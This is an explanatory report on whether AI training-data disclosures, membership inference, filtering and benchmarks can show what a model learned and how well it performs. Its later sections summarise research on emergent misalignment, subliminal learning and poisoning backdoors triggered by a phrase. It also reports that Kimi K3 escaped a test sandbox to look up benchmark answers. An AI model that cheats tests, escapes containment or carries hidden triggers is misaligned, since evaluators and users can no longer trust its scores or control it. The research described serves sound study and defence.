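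### Three gaps, and the lesson of food labels

Shen and colleagues describe three gaps. The specification gap is between a law's aims and the disclosures it requires. The enforcement gap is between what the law requires and what companies accurately disclose. The impact gap is between accurate disclosure and any change in how companies behave.

Enforcement is weak in California. AB 2013 would most likely be enforced through the state's unfair competition law, which caps civil penalties at $2,500 per violation. Anthropic's copyright settlement cost $1.5 billion. A developer that had used pirated books would therefore risk far more by admitting it than by publishing a vague summary. Private plaintiffs have little reason to sue, since they must show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure, and even then they cannot collect penalties. EU fines are a stronger deterrent, at up to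 €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Shen and colleagues argue that the nutrition label on American food is a poor model for AI disclosure, though campaigners often cite it as one. Their evidence includes random samples that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took in 1994, in which 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content.

The figure is correct, but it comes from the worst of a fairly good set of results. GAO's *Food Labeling* (2008), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, gives the other results. The FDA tested 300 products and found that 48% were outside the allowed range for vitamin A, and 48% for vitamin C, but 87% of the labelled values across all nutrients were within range. Labels were 94% accurate for fat, which most shoppers were looking for, and 93% accurate for calories, according to Deseret News' *Most food labels are accurate* (1994). When the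 FDA repeated the tests in 1996, 91% of all values were within range, and the failures for vitamin C had fallen to 12%. Vitamin A was still wrong almost half the time, which the FDA (1996) attributed partly to the difficulty of measuring it.

Shen and colleagues are right that enforcement was limited. GAO found that by 2008 the FDA had done no random sampling since the 1990s. In ten years, the FDA's actions over food labels had led to 21 seizures and two injunctions. The agency found violations in 24% of the 1,651 products it tested between 2000 and 2006, but its inspectors had often picked those products because the labels already looked wrong. The Department of Agriculture, which shares responsibility for food labels, has apparently also given up random sampling, according to The Regulatory Review's *Bringing Transparency Back to U.S. Food Law*.

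At least in the 1990s, American food labels were mostly accurate without much policing. One likely reason is that anyone can buy a packet and send it to a laboratory. Rivals can do this as easily as regulators, and they do sue. The juice company POM Wonderful took Coca-Cola to the Supreme Court over the label on a pomegranate drink. No laboratory can test a language model and list what its developer trained it on, so the accuracy of food labels gives little reassurance that AI developers' training data disclosures would be accurate.

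Food labels have also had some impact. Manufacturers reduced or removed trans fats in many products after US rules required them to list these fats from January 2006, as *How Much Can Product Reformulation Improve Diet Quality in Households with Children* recounts. A systematic review, *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, found that the effect depends on the label's design. Manufacturers changed their recipes in all but one of the studies of labels that interpret the numbers for shoppers, as traffic-light colours do. Two studies of labels without any interpretation found no effect. The trans-fat line was also only a number, but it concerned a single substance that shoppers had heard was bad for them and that manufacturers could replace. Training data has no obvious equivalent. Shen and colleagues suggest that every model that writes news well may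 need copyrighted text, in which case a buyer who objects would have no alternative model to choose.

A disclosure rule can also produce useless warnings. After US law required labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more foods began to list it, because companies risk less by over-reporting sesame than by leaving it out. OpenAI's two "may" statements protect the company in the same way.

Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for journalists, academics and non-profit groups, who can interpret them for everyone else. The AI Accountability Lab already does this by grading EU summaries.

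### Checking a statement against the model

Researchers have two main ways to look for training data in a finished model. With membership inference, they look for traces of a text in the probabilities the model assigns to the text's words. With extraction, they try to make the model write the text out.

Membership inference works because training on a text usually raises the probability the model assigns to it a little. It is hard to know what that probability would have been without the training, since a formulaic text scores highly even if it was not in the training data. Many early evaluations compared old documents, which were probably in the training data, with documents too new to be in it, so they partly measured how writing had changed. On several of these benchmarks, programs that never used the model beat the methods being tested.

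Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, avoided this flaw with a controlled experiment. They used OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its training data. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and tossed a coin to choose one document from each pair. Then they re-ran the last stage before post-training, 50 billion tokens long, with the chosen documents inserted. The institute's original run served as a twin, since it had seen the same data in the same order except for the insertions. For each document they calculated a gain:

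gain = average log-probability per token in the new model − the same average in the twin

They then subtracted the gain of the partner that they had left out, to remove any improvement that came from training on similar material.

When a document was new to the model, a single exposure left a clear trace on average, raising the probability of each token by about 2%. In 85% of pairs, the inserted document gained more than its partner. But gains varied so much between documents that the trace was rarely enough to identify a particular one. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unseen documents, the main test detected only 3.8% of the inserted ones. The most sensitive version, which used a separate threshold for each type of text, detected 31%. Both figures depend on comparison with the twin model, which no real investigator would have. Methods that used no comparison model did little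 better than guessing.

Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, if one in every 500 candidate documents was in the training data, more than 99% of the documents the main test flagged would not have been in it.

Training on a whole collection is much easier to detect. With the twin, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a set of documents. It took 14 pairs with a model retrained from the published recipe, and 87 with only an earlier published version of the model. A publisher with a hundred titles may therefore be able to show that a model trained on them, even though a novelist with one book cannot. The novelist would have a better chance if the book appeared in the training data several times. In a sample of about a hundred pairs, the main test detected 79% of the papers that Banaei and colleagues had inserted eight times, and a popular novel may well appear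 on the web that often.

The publisher would also need closely comparable texts that the developer certainly did not use. Most of the inserted material was scientific papers, and the new model improved even on papers it had never seen, by more than the effect of including a paper in its training data. An investigator who compared 13 unseen papers with unseen posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, would wrongly conclude more than 99.9% of the time that the model had trained on the papers. A developer can also block the procedure by withholding token probabilities from outsiders.

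Extraction can produce more dramatic evidence. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models with downloadable parameters on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers have used. Starting at every tenth character of each book, they took a passage of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of 50 separate ones, so even if the model gave every token a 90% chance, the result would be only about 0.5%. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%, a level that ordinary prose almost never reaches unless the model has memorised it.

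Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, and it wrote out a nearly perfect copy of the *Harry Potter* book when given only the opening words. Meta had trained this model on Books3, so the books it did not reproduce were presumably in its training data too. Failing to extract a text therefore does not show that the text was absent from the training data. The model may have learned little from it, or may have memorised it but no one has found the right prompt to extract it.

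Apparent successes can also mislead if the matching passages are short. Researchers normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, criticises *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that models could reproduce up to 90% of a book after some further training. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* counted matches of only five words, such as "two cups on the table", which anyone might write. It also prompted the models with detailed plot summaries that could give away the wording, and pooled 100 attempts at every excerpt, or about a hundred times as much text as the book contains. Cooper accepts that the longest passages in the paper, some of them hundreds of words, are genuine. He published his criticism because people preparing copyright lawsuits wanted to cite the 90% figure.

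A long match is strong evidence that a model memorised a text, but the developer's files may not contain the text in that exact form. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, count a text as part of the training data if the data contains any run of *n* tokens from it, where the researcher chooses *n*. They found that models could complete some texts word for word even when the texts failed this test, apparently by joining smaller fragments. An inspector could therefore search the dataset for a novelist's sentences and find none, even though the model can recite them. Shen and colleagues warn that developers could use a text and still evade such a search. Membership queries would have the same weakness unless they also caught paraphrases and altered copies.

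An outsider can thus sometimes prove that a developer's statement is false, but has almost no way to prove that it is complete. Shen and colleagues suggest that authors could plant distinctive phrases in their work and look for them in later models. They also suggest that developers could commit cryptographically to a dataset before training, and afterwards prove that they used nothing else. Planted phrases can't help with books that developers have already used, and proofs for frontier-scale training runs are still a research problem. For now, the surest check is to inspect the data itself. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a US court allowed the authors suing OpenAI to do this.

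### Publishing everything

A few developers make their training data public. The Allen Institute's OLMo models and EleutherAI's Pythia come with their data and code as well as their parameters, according to the analyst firm RedMonk. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that a public consortium in Switzerland has released the parameters, data and training code of a national model. The description fits Apertus, the model with the highest-graded EU summary.

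Open Future's *AI Act fails to set meaningful dataset transparency standards* (2024) argues that access to datasets lets researchers reproduce each other's results and helps smaller companies compete. In its statement to the US advisory panel, Hugging Face added that outsiders with the data can examine whether a developer's measures to reduce risk worked. Ordinary users can benefit too. The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace finds passages in an answer from one of the institute's models that appear word for word in the training data, and shows the documents containing them. If the model gives a suspicious date, a user can check whether a web page in the training data gives the same one. A match doesn't prove that the page caused the answer, since the model might have produced the same words without it.

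The experiment by Banaei and colleagues shows how much researchers can learn when a developer releases everything. They needed the full 8.3 tebibytes of data to check that their test documents were new to the model, the exact order of the data to rebuild the training run, and copies of the model saved during training to track each document's effect over time. The effect faded quickly, and documents inserted in roughly the first sixth of the training stage had kept at most 21% of their peak effect by its end. After post-training, 89% of the average effect remained. These results come from one small model, and no outsider can repeat the experiment on a frontier model to see whether they hold there.

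Full release is rare even among companies that call their models open. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the "data recipe" that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. This standard is fairly modest, since it requires a detailed account of the data but not necessarily the data itself. RedMonk found no open-source AI among 40 models by a similar standard, and it considers OLMo and Pythia not especially competitive with those models. That doesn't show that openness makes models worse, since the makers of OLMo and Pythia also have far less money than the leading companies. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* defends the organisation's definition on the ground that people cannot properly study or modify a system with the parameters alone.

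Developers often say they share less about their data because of the threat of litigation, according to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*. There are also good reasons not to publish some datasets. If a dataset contains private posts or pirated novels, publishing it would distribute them again, which would do the most harm to the people with the strongest interest in knowing what it contains. Court-supervised inspection or access for an approved auditor would serve these people better, but it would not allow the open research that OLMo has made possible.

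### What a list of contents leaves out

Will Orr, who studies how people make datasets, argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026) that even a complete list of a dataset's contents would give little insight into why the developer included them or how anyone could contest the choice. One of his examples is web crawlers. Outsiders do not know how the leading companies' crawlers find new pages or prioritise them for collection. Research on crawling suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. Orr says that developers improvise many of these choices, and that documentation written afterwards makes them look orderly and inevitable.

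Interviews with dataset creators give his objection some support. Orr and Crawford, in *The social construction of datasets*, found that creators relied on shortcuts to compile data and judge its quality, and were ambivalent about who should be accountable for the result. The standard forms for documenting datasets may not help much. *From Reflection to Repair* (2026), a review of 59 academic works on dataset documentation tools, found that the tools' creators shared the goals of transparency and accountability but pursued them in radically different ways. They also tended to build overly general tools that reflected their own needs.

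A defender of summaries can reply that people need to know a developer included a source before they can challenge the reasons for including it. Hugging Face concedes that a list of datasets and sources is not enough for full accountability, but argues that other forms of oversight depend on it. With such a list, researchers can check the websites that contribute most for bias, or check licensing deals for signs that a few companies are cornering the supply of data. Despite the poor grades they have given, Blankvoort and colleagues think the EU's summary could be the biggest advance so far in openness about training data.

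A developer's reasons for choosing its training data are also harder to check than the data's contents. An inspector with access to the data can find out whether it includes a website, but a developer asked why it chose that website can give any reason that sounds acceptable. Notes and messages from the time of the decision would be better evidence than an explanation written for publication, and a court or regulator is more likely than the public to obtain them.

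How much the reasons matter depends on who is asking. An auditor who finds few Basque pages in the training data needs to know whether the developer's filter discarded others or its crawler never found them, because the remedies differ. The novelist wants to know whether the developer used her book and where it got the copy, and she can pursue a claim without learning why it wanted the book.

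## Does knowing the training data show whether a system works?

The buyer in Judge Bernal's example would judge a model's reliability by whether its developer had trained it on certain medical data. That judgement may be right, but it assumes that a model is good at a subject if it was trained on it and bad at it otherwise. People assume the same about danger when they expect a model to be safe because its developer removed dangerous material from the training data. Several teams have tested this assumption by changing a model's training data and measuring what the model then did.

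### Removing material from the data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model trained without text about dangerous biology would stay ignorant of it. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the text unfiltered for one model, and for the most strictly filtered one they removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pre-training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A blocklist also catches harmless biology, so for another model they used a small classifier to check the flagged documents from the final stage and restored those it classified as harmless.

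O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on questions about fairly harmless subjects related to biological weapons. When the models had to rate each possible answer without being shown the others, the filtered ones did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge and common sense, they did about as well as the unfiltered model. The researchers also tried to undo the filtering by training the models on about 300 million tokens of the missing subject matter. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models whose safeguards were added after pre-training.

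So a model can lack knowledge because its developer left it out of the training data. But the filtered models still answered well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. This matters to the hospital because software that summarises a patient's notes always receives the notes as input. A model trained on few discharge letters might still summarise them competently, although condensing a whole file is much harder than answering a multiple-choice question about one passage.

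O'Brien and colleagues also wrongly predicted the effect of some of their own data. They expected training on documents containing false biology to suppress the real knowledge further, but it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that text resembling real biology helped the models guess. Filtering also seems to work less well on tendencies than on facts. In earlier experiments by other teams, models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained on the unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is because a precise scientific fact comes from a few documents, whereas a model can be abusive or compliant without any precise knowledge.

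Moonshot, a Chinese developer, has tried filtering on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It released the model through its own apps and programming interface in October 2026 and planned to publish the parameters for public download by 4 November. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company had removed cyberattack material from the training text and from the reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general coding skills. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material.

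The cuts therefore doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. But it still solved 81%, compared with 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3. Someone who knew only that Moonshot had removed the hacking material would probably have greatly underestimated the model's hacking ability. The model probably kept much of that ability because exploiting a flaw takes many of the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to preserve. The company also built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so anything K3 had learned about attacks may have carried over.

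Moonshot and O'Brien's team both measured the effect of filtering by comparing models trained with and without it. They could not have determined from a list of deleted documents whether the effect would be 9.5 points, 60 points or none. Developers usually publish neither the list nor the comparison. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering harmful text out of their pre-training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that the filtering worked.

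### What a reader of the data would miss

In the filtering experiments, researchers knew which abilities to test, but training data sometimes affects a model in a different area from the one the data covers. In emergent misalignment, a finished model is fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow kind of bad answer and becomes harmful on unrelated subjects.

Researchers first saw this with insecure computer code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) extended the experiment to eight fields of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct, a subtly wrong and an obviously wrong answer. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested the copies with 44 prompts. They counted a response as misaligned if it showed malicious intent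 towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

The copies trained on correct answers behaved normally, but those trained on wrong answers in any of the fields became broadly misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained only on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Someone who read the car dataset would have expected a model trained on it to give bad advice about cars. The subtly wrong answers contained plausible technical detail, so it would have taken a mechanic to spot the errors. Training on these answers produced slightly more misalignment than training on the obviously wrong ones. The scoring may explain some of the difference, because obviously wrong data tended to make a model's answers absurd, and Wang and colleagues did not count absurd answers as misaligned.

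The way a dataset presents its material can matter as much as the material itself. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) fine-tuned an open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on narrow bad advice, after which 27.7% of its judged answers were broadly misaligned. He also compared insecure code with the same code framed as educational. The code without that framing pushed the model harder towards misalignment from the first parameter update.

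In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of emergent misalignment in pre-training data. They searched a million web documents for those most closely connected with the internal features that drive it, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful acts. Fine-tuning a model on these documents did not reliably make it misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers derived from the same content did. A public summary of training data could easily describe both datasets in the same words.

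Later training can also cancel the effect of earlier data. Wang and colleagues started with a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. After they fine-tuned it on 200 harmless examples, the misalignment was gone. Someone who had inspected only the insecure code would have wrongly expected the final model to be harmful.

An expert could see that the bad advice was bad, but a model can also pick up a trait from data that looks entirely innocent. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a copy of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls, and had this "teacher" write lists of numbers. They discarded anything that was not a plain list, kept 10,000 examples, and fine-tuned a fresh copy, the "student", on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl 12% of the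 time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Cloud and colleagues call this effect subliminal learning.

Harmful behaviour spread in the same way when the teacher was a copy of the larger GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the data, but the student still gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time. Students of well-behaved teachers did so less than 1% of the time. When the misaligned teacher instead wrote out its reasoning on primary-school maths problems, its student gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time. The researchers had kept only solutions that reached the right answer and that another model judged free of any sign of misalignment.

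Researchers looked for traces of the teacher model's traits in the data in three ways. People read the most frequent outputs, a language model classified the samples, and the researchers put the data in a model's prompt instead of training the model on it. None of these methods reliably found traces of the traits.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. Suppose the student and the teacher start with identical parameters, and training moves the teacher's parameters a small distance. The student then takes one small training step towards copying the teacher's outputs, on any subject. Except in a vanishingly rare case, that step moves the student's parameters at least partly in the same direction as the teacher's, so the student also improves at whatever the teacher was learning.

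In the experiments, too, traits passed reliably only between models with the same or a closely matched starting point. Knowing which model generated the data is therefore more useful for assessing this risk than reading the data. The public summaries contain some of this information. An evaluator who knows that GPT-5.4 generated some of GPT-5.5's training data has a reason to look for GPT-5.4's faults in GPT-5.5. That does not show that GPT-5.5 inherited any, and Cloud and colleagues used much simpler prompts than a frontier developer would.

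Harmful material can also be visible but too rare to find. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to make the models write gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

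An auditor with a sample of the data would almost certainly miss the planted documents. If the clean documents were about as long as the planted ones, that model's dataset contained some 155 million documents. An auditor who read 10,000 of them at random would have a 1.6% chance of finding even one planted document.

Ordinary testing would probably miss the attack too, because the model behaves normally until the phrase appears in a prompt. In this case, access to the full dataset could reveal what a performance test misses, because a program can search all the data. Anthropic, which took part in the study, thinks defenders have some advantage because they can inspect the data and the trained model after the attacker has chosen the poisoned documents. It also says it is unclear whether so few documents would be enough to attack larger models or to cause behaviour more harmful than gibberish.

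### Test questions in the training data

Interpreting a model's test scores requires information about its training data. Developers often test models on published benchmarks, and the questions, or near copies of them, can end up in the training data of later models. This is called train-test overlap. A model may answer such questions from memory, so its score can overstate how well it would do on new ones.

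The size of the effect depends on the share of the test's items that the model has seen, which the formula calls *c*:

score = c × (accuracy on seen items) + (1 − c) × (accuracy on unseen items)

Rearranged, this gives the figure that a buyer wants:

accuracy on unseen items = (score − c × accuracy on seen items) ÷ (1 − c)

Suppose a model scores 85% on a set of medical questions. Its training data contained 30% of the questions, and it gets 98% of those right. These contribute 0.30 × 98 = 29.4 points. The other 55.6 points come from the remaining 70% of the test, so the model's accuracy there is 55.6 ÷ 0.70 = 79.4%. A second model that scores 82% without having any of the questions in its training data does better on unseen questions, despite its lower overall score.

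If the developer publishes only the 30% figure, the buyer can still work out a range for the model's accuracy on unseen questions. The low end is (85 − 30) ÷ 0.70 = 78.6%, which assumes the model got every seen question right. The high end is 85%, which assumes it did equally well on both groups. The rival's 82% falls inside this range, so the buyer cannot tell which model is better.

The upper limit holds only if the model does at least as well on seen questions as on unseen ones. This is usually a safe assumption, but it could fail if the questions that people copy most often are also the hardest. If the developer discloses nothing about overlap, the range is very wide. A model that had memorised 85% of the test could score 85% while failing every other question. The score alone doesn't rule this out, though nobody expects a real model to be that bad.

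Higher accuracy on seen questions than on unseen ones also doesn't prove that the model memorised anything, since the seen questions may be easier. The experiment by Banaei and colleagues showed that a model usually retains little of a text after a single exposure, so a question that appeared once in the data may have helped very little. A model is more likely to memorise a popular benchmark that has been copied from site to site.

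A developer can look for overlap by searching its data for runs of words from each question. The result depends on what it counts as a match, since long exact matches miss reworded or translated questions and short ones catch common phrases. Shen and colleagues call overlap "a fuzzy concept" because a match means more when the text is long and unusual, and they mention keyword searches and approximate matching as alternatives. If a narrow search of the data in the example found only a third of the seen questions, the developer would honestly report 10% overlap, and a buyer would calculate that the model's accuracy on unseen questions was at least 83.3%. The true figure is 79.4%, so an overlap figure is of little use without the search rule used to produce it.

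Outsiders usually can't search the training data. They can try membership inference or extraction, which have the weaknesses already described. They can also write new questions of the same kind and see whether the system's score drops. A drop suggests that the original test overlapped with the training data, if the new questions are no harder than the old ones.

Disclosing when training data was collected helps testers choose questions the model hasn't seen. OpenAI was still collecting data for GPT-6 Astra on 6 August 2026, so any question that was public before then could have reached the model. To be sure of avoiding overlap, a tester needs questions written after collection ended, or questions that have never left the tester's own computers. Even a new public test needs supervision if the model can go online. Constantin reports that in August, Kimi K3 escaped from a restricted test environment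 and looked for a benchmark's answers on the internet, which no account of its training data would have revealed.

Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index, including top-scoring IBM, adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. The new laws are unlikely to change this, because neither AB 2013's twelve topics nor the EU's form covers overlap. Yet a developer could report the share of test items found in the training data, the accuracy on seen and unseen items, and the rule used to search for overlap without naming any source. Outsiders would have to take these figures on trust, but they could use them to correct a test score.

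The hospital can largely avoid the problem by testing the software on its own notes. The notes are private, so *c* should be close to zero unless the hospital or one of its suppliers has shared the records with a developer, or staff have pasted notes into a chatbot that trains on conversations. Developers' disclosures about their data can still help the hospital decide how much to trust a published medical score and which weaknesses to look for in its trial. Bernal's buyer would learn about as much from hearing that a developer had trained on medical records. To find out whether the software leaves out a penicillin allergy, the hospital has to give it the notes of patients who have one and read the summaries.

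## What would show that a system performs as claimed?

Suppose the hospital gives the software the notes of 100 patients with a penicillin allergy, and all 100 summaries mention it. Software that omits 3% of allergies would still have about a 5% chance of doing this well. For a score to support a claim about performance, a tester has to state the claim exactly, find cases representative of those it covers, score them correctly, estimate how much chance could have affected the result, and let someone else repeat the test.

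### From a score to a claim

"The software summarises accurately" is too vague to test. The hospital could test a narrower claim: the current version omits the allergy from less than 1% of its summaries for adults on the medical wards who have a recorded drug allergy. This specifies the product, patients, error and acceptable rate. The hospital should also specify how staff will use the summary, since an omission matters less if the doctor has the allergy list open on the same screen.

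A random sample of the wards' patients with allergies would be a good test of this claim, unlike a set of tidy files chosen by the vendor. Sampling from all patients would be wasteful, because most may have no allergy for the software to omit.

Scoring is prone to error. A program that searches each summary for the word "penicillin" would pass one that says the patient tolerates penicillin and fail one that uses the abbreviation "PCN". Human readers make mistakes too. If they miss one omission in five, finding none in 300 files rules out omission rates above 1.25%, compared with 1% for perfect readers.

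Another team can repeat the test only if it knows the product's version and settings, how the hospital chose the files, and what the readers counted as an omission. The notes are private, but a second hospital can follow the same procedure with its own patients.

### Construct validity

Developers who cite benchmarks usually make a larger inference, from a score on a set of questions to an ability such as "medical reasoning". Construct validity is how well a score supports a claim about the ability the test is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe traits such as personality directly. A benchmark has low construct validity if a model can score well without the ability, or badly despite having it.

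In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well researchers deal with this problem. They searched 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences and selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine expert reviewers recorded how each paper defined the ability it tested, which tasks it used, how it scored the answers, and how it justified its claims.

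| Stage | What the reviewers found | What Bean and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the ability | 78.2% of papers gave a definition, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested | Define the ability precisely and measure its parts separately |
| Choosing tasks | Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks; 40.7% used artificial ones at least in part | Explain how the tasks relate to real applications |
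| Selecting items | 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get, and another 27.0% did so in part | Sample at random, or by category, from a defined range of tasks |
| Isolating the ability | 21.1% required structured answer formats, which can trip up a model that knows the answer | Test format-following separately and allow retries |
| Comparing scores | 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | Report the sample size and the uncertainty of every main score |
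| Justifying the claim | 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity | Explain each decision that leads from the definition to the claim |

Bean and colleagues also recommend checking for overlap between the training and test data, discussing the limits of any reused data, and analysing the model's errors. If most errors come from something other than the ability being tested, such as misreading long instructions, the benchmark needs fixing.

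Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area. The exact percentages are less certain because the two reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers they both coded (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some that developers rely on.

Bean and colleagues apply their advice to GSM8K, a popular benchmark of primary-school maths problems. They judge it generally valid as a test of such problems, although models did significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions overlapped with their training data. They are less comfortable with treating a GSM8K score as evidence of general logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Benchmarks that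 reuse human exams can mislead similarly. People who write exams that forbid calculators choose convenient numbers, so a high score does not show that a model can handle awkward ones.

Kearns, who co-wrote the review, tried to measure construct validity statistically in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025). If several tests measure the same ability, an estimate of that ability should predict how models will score on a related, held-back test. Kearns tried this with the results of 4,395 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of language and logic puzzles. A standard method from psychology produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the puzzles shared. Kearns argues that this factor mostly reflects the models' size, since bigger models do better at nearly everything, whereas other researchers had interpreted a similar factor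 as general ability.

When Kearns included size in the calculation, three main factors replaced the dominant one, and he interprets them as separate abilities. One mattered most for puzzles that require several steps of reasoning. His method predicted scores on held-back puzzles better than an existing method in 12 of 19 cases, and cut the average squared error from 1.47 to 1.16. But the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single puzzle type. Kearns also notes that the puzzles are contrived, mostly unlike real work, and irrelevant to safety. Nobody can yet use such a method to give the hospital a reliable number for "ability to summarise patient notes".

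### How many trials a claim needs

Even a perfectly valid test has a limited number of questions, so luck affects the score. For a score *p* on *n* independent questions, the usual 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If a model answers 90% of 500 questions correctly, the margin of error is 2.6 points, so its accuracy on questions of this kind is probably between 87.4% and 92.6%. Halving the margin would take four times as many questions.

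Suppose a rival model gets 88% on the same 500 questions. The two-point gap is stronger evidence of a real difference if the models rarely disagree. If there were 12 questions that only the first model got right and 2 that only the rival got right, equally good models would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time. If the numbers were 50 and 40, chance could easily explain the gap. The total scores are the same in both cases, so buyers can tell the two cases apart only if the developer publishes the results for each question.

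Claims about rare failures need much larger tests. If a system fails at a rate *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The hospital therefore needs about 300 patients with allergies, and no omissions, to support its claim of a rate below 1%. A developer who claims fewer than one failure in 10,000 needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure turns up, the developer needs about 47,000 trials in total, with no other failures.

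Small failure rates also add up when a system works in many steps, as AI agents do. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, a 20-step task succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰) and a 100-step task only about 37%. To complete 20-step tasks 99% of the time, the system could fail at only about one step in 2,000.

### When trials are not independent

These formulas assume that the result of one trial gives no information about the next. Tests often break this assumption. If a test asks five questions about the same patient's file, for example, a single misreading can spoil all five answers. If 500 questions come in 100 groups of five, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, they give only as much information as about 167 independent questions. The margin of error on a 90% score then grows from 2.6 percentage points to 4.6.

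Repeating a test has a similar problem. A developer could run a system 1,000 times on each of 30 patient files and report 30,000 trials without an error. That would show that the system is consistent on those 30 files, but it would show very little about how the system performs on other patients' files.

In a long task, dependence between failures at different steps can raise or lower the overall success rate. If each of 20 steps fails in 1% of runs, and all the failures happen in the same runs, the whole task succeeds 99% of the time. If every failure happens in a different run, it succeeds 80% of the time. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes can do better than either figure, so testers should measure complete tasks rather than multiply the success rates of single steps.

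Failures can also cluster after release. Hospitals that use the same model share its parameters, so a fault that affects one can affect them all on the same day. Some failures occur only when somebody causes them. The models poisoned with 250 documents behaved normally unless a prompt contained a particular phrase. They could have passed 30,000 ordinary trials and still failed as soon as someone who knew the phrase used it.

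### A proof that a computer has checked

Mathematics offers evidence that does not depend on sampling. OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, dated 26 October 2026, that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a certain kind of logical formula true. Under the hypothesis, the time any algorithm needs to solve 3-SAT must grow at least as fast as 2^(cn), where *n* is the number of variables and *c* is some constant above zero.

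OpenAI's AI found an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the main part of the running time as

2^O(n log log n ÷ √(log n))

As *n* grows, the exponent eventually falls below *cn*, however small *c* is. Other researchers soon posted simpler proofs.

OpenAI also supplied a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics precisely enough that a computer can check it. A small program called the kernel confirms that every step follows from the rules. The check is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, so readers don't need to know about the model's training data or its record on other problems.

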